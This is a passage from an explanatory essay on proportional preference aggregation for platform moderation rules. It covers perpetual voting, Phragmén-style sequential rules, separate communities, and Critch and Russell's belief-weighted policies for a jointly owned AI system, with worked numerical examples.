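Another approach is to count directly how many issues each group wins. The legal scholar Lani Guinier argued in the 1990s that a permanent majority should take turns with the minority instead of winning every time. Voting theorists have since worked out how to do this when many groups overlap. Under *perpetual voting*, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020, people who have lost earlier votes get more weight in later ones.

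In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Nikhil Chandak, Shashank Goel and Dominik Peters studied what such rules can guarantee. In each round, people say which options they approve. If 40% of the people can agree on an option in every round, that group should approve of at least about 40% of the decisions. A stronger version covers groups that agree only some of the time. If the same 40% agree in five rounds out of ten, they have a claim to 40% of those five, or two decisions.

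One of the rules they analysed is based on an idea of the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén. Each decision costs 1 unit, which the people who approve it share. The rule picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest total cost per person. Suppose six users back R's side on ten issues and four back K's side:

| Issue | Total cost per person if R's side wins | Total cost per person if K's side wins | Winner |
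|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | R's side |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | K's side |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | R's side |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | R's side (tie) |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | K's side |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | R's side |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | K's side |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | R's side |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | R's side (tie) |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.00 | K's side |

K's supporters win four of the ten issues, their exact share, and the only question left to a tie-breaking rule is who wins issues 4 and 9. (Here ties go to the larger camp.)

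The result is a coherent policy if the ten issues are separate questions, such as demeaning jokes, swearing, nudity in art, spoilers and gambling advertisements. The platform then has ten rules that apply to everyone. But if the issues are ten copies of the same joke, the rule removes six and keeps four, creating a checkerboard policy that treats identical jokes differently.

Sometimes it is harder to tell which issues should be treated as one. Suppose a platform must decide whether to remove demeaning jokes about each of ten religions. These look like ten separate issues, but treating them that way would protect six religions and not the other four, only because of the order of the votes. The platform should treat all ten as a single issue unless it can justify the difference without appealing to whose turn it was. Issues also belong together if one decision affects the value of another,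 as with the two stages of a drug treatment.

The order matters even when the issues are properly separate. K's supporters win issues 2, 5, 7 and 10, which may not be the ones they care about. Suppose they care three times as much about four of the issues as about the other six, while R's supporters care three times as much about those six. If each side wins the issues it cares about most, K's supporters get 67% of what they want, weighted by importance (12 of 18 units), and R's supporters get 82% (18 of 22). If importance plays no role in who wins, they can expect 40% and 60%. The platform can make such trades only if it looks at the whole list before deciding, so it does better to write a complete policy at once than to take questions as they arrive.

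People can manipulate this rule by hiding their agreement. Suppose two further issues come first, and everyone agrees on them. If K's supporters say they don't approve of either option, the rule counts both decisions entirely against R's supporters. K's supporters then win five of the ten disputed issues instead of four. The platform can prevent this trick by not counting an option against anyone when it has no opponents.

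The rule requires only a list of the options each person approves, and it gives everyone the same weight. But the operator controls the list of issues. If she splits an unimportant question into three, K's supporters may use up their wins on it. A proportional share of the issues also doesn't protect anyone from a terrible decision on one of them, so questions such as whether to allow threats shouldn't be among the issues traded.

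### Different rules for different communities

Sometimes the platform doesn't need one rule for the whole site. It can remove demeaning jokes in most places and let K's supporters run a section where the jokes stay up. Users can then choose a section whose rules they accept, as they can with separate websites. Two identical jokes may get different decisions because their authors chose to post them in different sections. If the platform secretly assigned users to sections, it would again be drawing a policy for each person.

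How well this works depends on the share *s* of jokes posted in K's section that reach R's supporters. Suppose R and K are each worth 1 to their supporters, as before. Then K's supporters get 1, R's supporters get 1 − *s*, and the average is 1 − 0.6*s*. Policy C gives everyone 0.8, so the average is higher than under C if *s* is less than a third. But R's supporters would prefer C if *s* is more than a fifth.

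This calculation counts only readers. A joke that mocks a particular person can hurt her even if it appears in a section she never visits, because her employer or classmates might see it. She also has no vote in that section, so its members can approve the joke unanimously and still wrong her.

Separate rules don't solve conflicts over scarce goods, either. If two hospitals draw kidneys from the same pool, each can't simply follow its own doctors' principles, because a kidney given to a patient at one hospital is lost to patients at the other. Each community may also contain a new minority. Its members can leave if another community suits them, but leaving is hard if their friends or customers stay behind.

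People reveal their preferences by choosing a section, and the members of each section set its rules, so the platform doesn't need to measure preferences in detail. It still needs evidence about what happens outside a section, and decisions about that can't be left to the section's members.

The same limit applies to whole AI systems. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider two nations that can't agree on a policy for a powerful AI system they might own together. Each may build its own instead. If this leads to an arms race, both have less time to make their systems safe, so the separate systems affect each other even before anyone uses them. Critch and Russell therefore look for shared policies that both nations would prefer to building their own systems.

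### People who expect different things

People who share a system may disagree about facts as well as goals. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this bet to sharing.

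A policy is efficient if no other policy gives one person a higher expected value, by her own beliefs, without giving another a lower one. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is efficient only if it settles such bets. The system starts with a weight for each person and multiplies it by the probability, under that person's beliefs, of what the system has observed so far. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of expected values, each calculated from that person's own beliefs.

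Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.5 and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets it all. If they had each been only 60% sure, the weights would have been 0.3 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake would then have scored 9 and splitting it 10, so the robot would have split it. With equal starting weights, the bet replaces splitting only if Alice and Bob are each more than two-thirds sure.

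If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, their weights never change relative to each other, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. If their beliefs differ, a robot that uses fixed weights can't give both of them an expected 27.

The bet is attractive only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet produces 30 units in total, while sharing produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, each person gets 15 on average instead of 20. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because people support the same plan for contradictory reasons.

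On a platform, the weights can shift much further. Suppose R's supporters put the chance that complaints will rise each month at 60%, and K's supporters put it at 40%. R's supporters start with 60% of the weight and K's with 40%. If complaints fall for five months in a row, K's supporters have about 84% of the weight, and after ten such months they have 97%.

R's supporters may still think demeaning jokes are wrong, regardless of how many people complain. They lost their influence over a moral question because they were worse at forecasting complaints. Even if they accepted the rule at the start, they have good reason to resent it later, and users who joined afterwards never accepted it. Critch and Russell mention that such contracts work only if people are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

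They also assume that, before the system starts, people know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. This might be realistic for two companies negotiating a contract to share a robot, but not for millions of users. A platform can avoid the problem by using the best available forecast for everybody and keeping the weights on people's goals fixed. Both camps would then expect less at the start than they would from a bet, but neither would lose its say by being wrong about the facts.

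### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs to know | Who sets the weights | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare floors | How strongly each person feels, on a common scale | The designer, through starting weights and floors | Disputes over a single issue; exaggeration |
| Voting by volume | How each person ranks all possible policies | Everyone counts equally, but the designer defines the cases | Very large systems; policies with many kinds of cases |
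| Share of the issues | Which options each person approves on each issue | Everyone counts equally, but the operator lists the issues | Issues that are really one issue; hidden agreement |
| Separate communities | Which community people choose, and who else is affected | The members of each community | Spillover; scarce goods from a shared pool |
| Weights that follow predictions | Each person's goals and forecasts | The parties at the start, then events | Losers who reject the bet; people who join later |

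A platform can also combine these methods. It could draw up a package of ten rules by letting each camp win the issues it cares about most, then check the package against the welfare floor based on random dictatorship. If the package left K's supporters with less than the 40% they could expect from sampling, they could cite the shortfall and ask for a better package.
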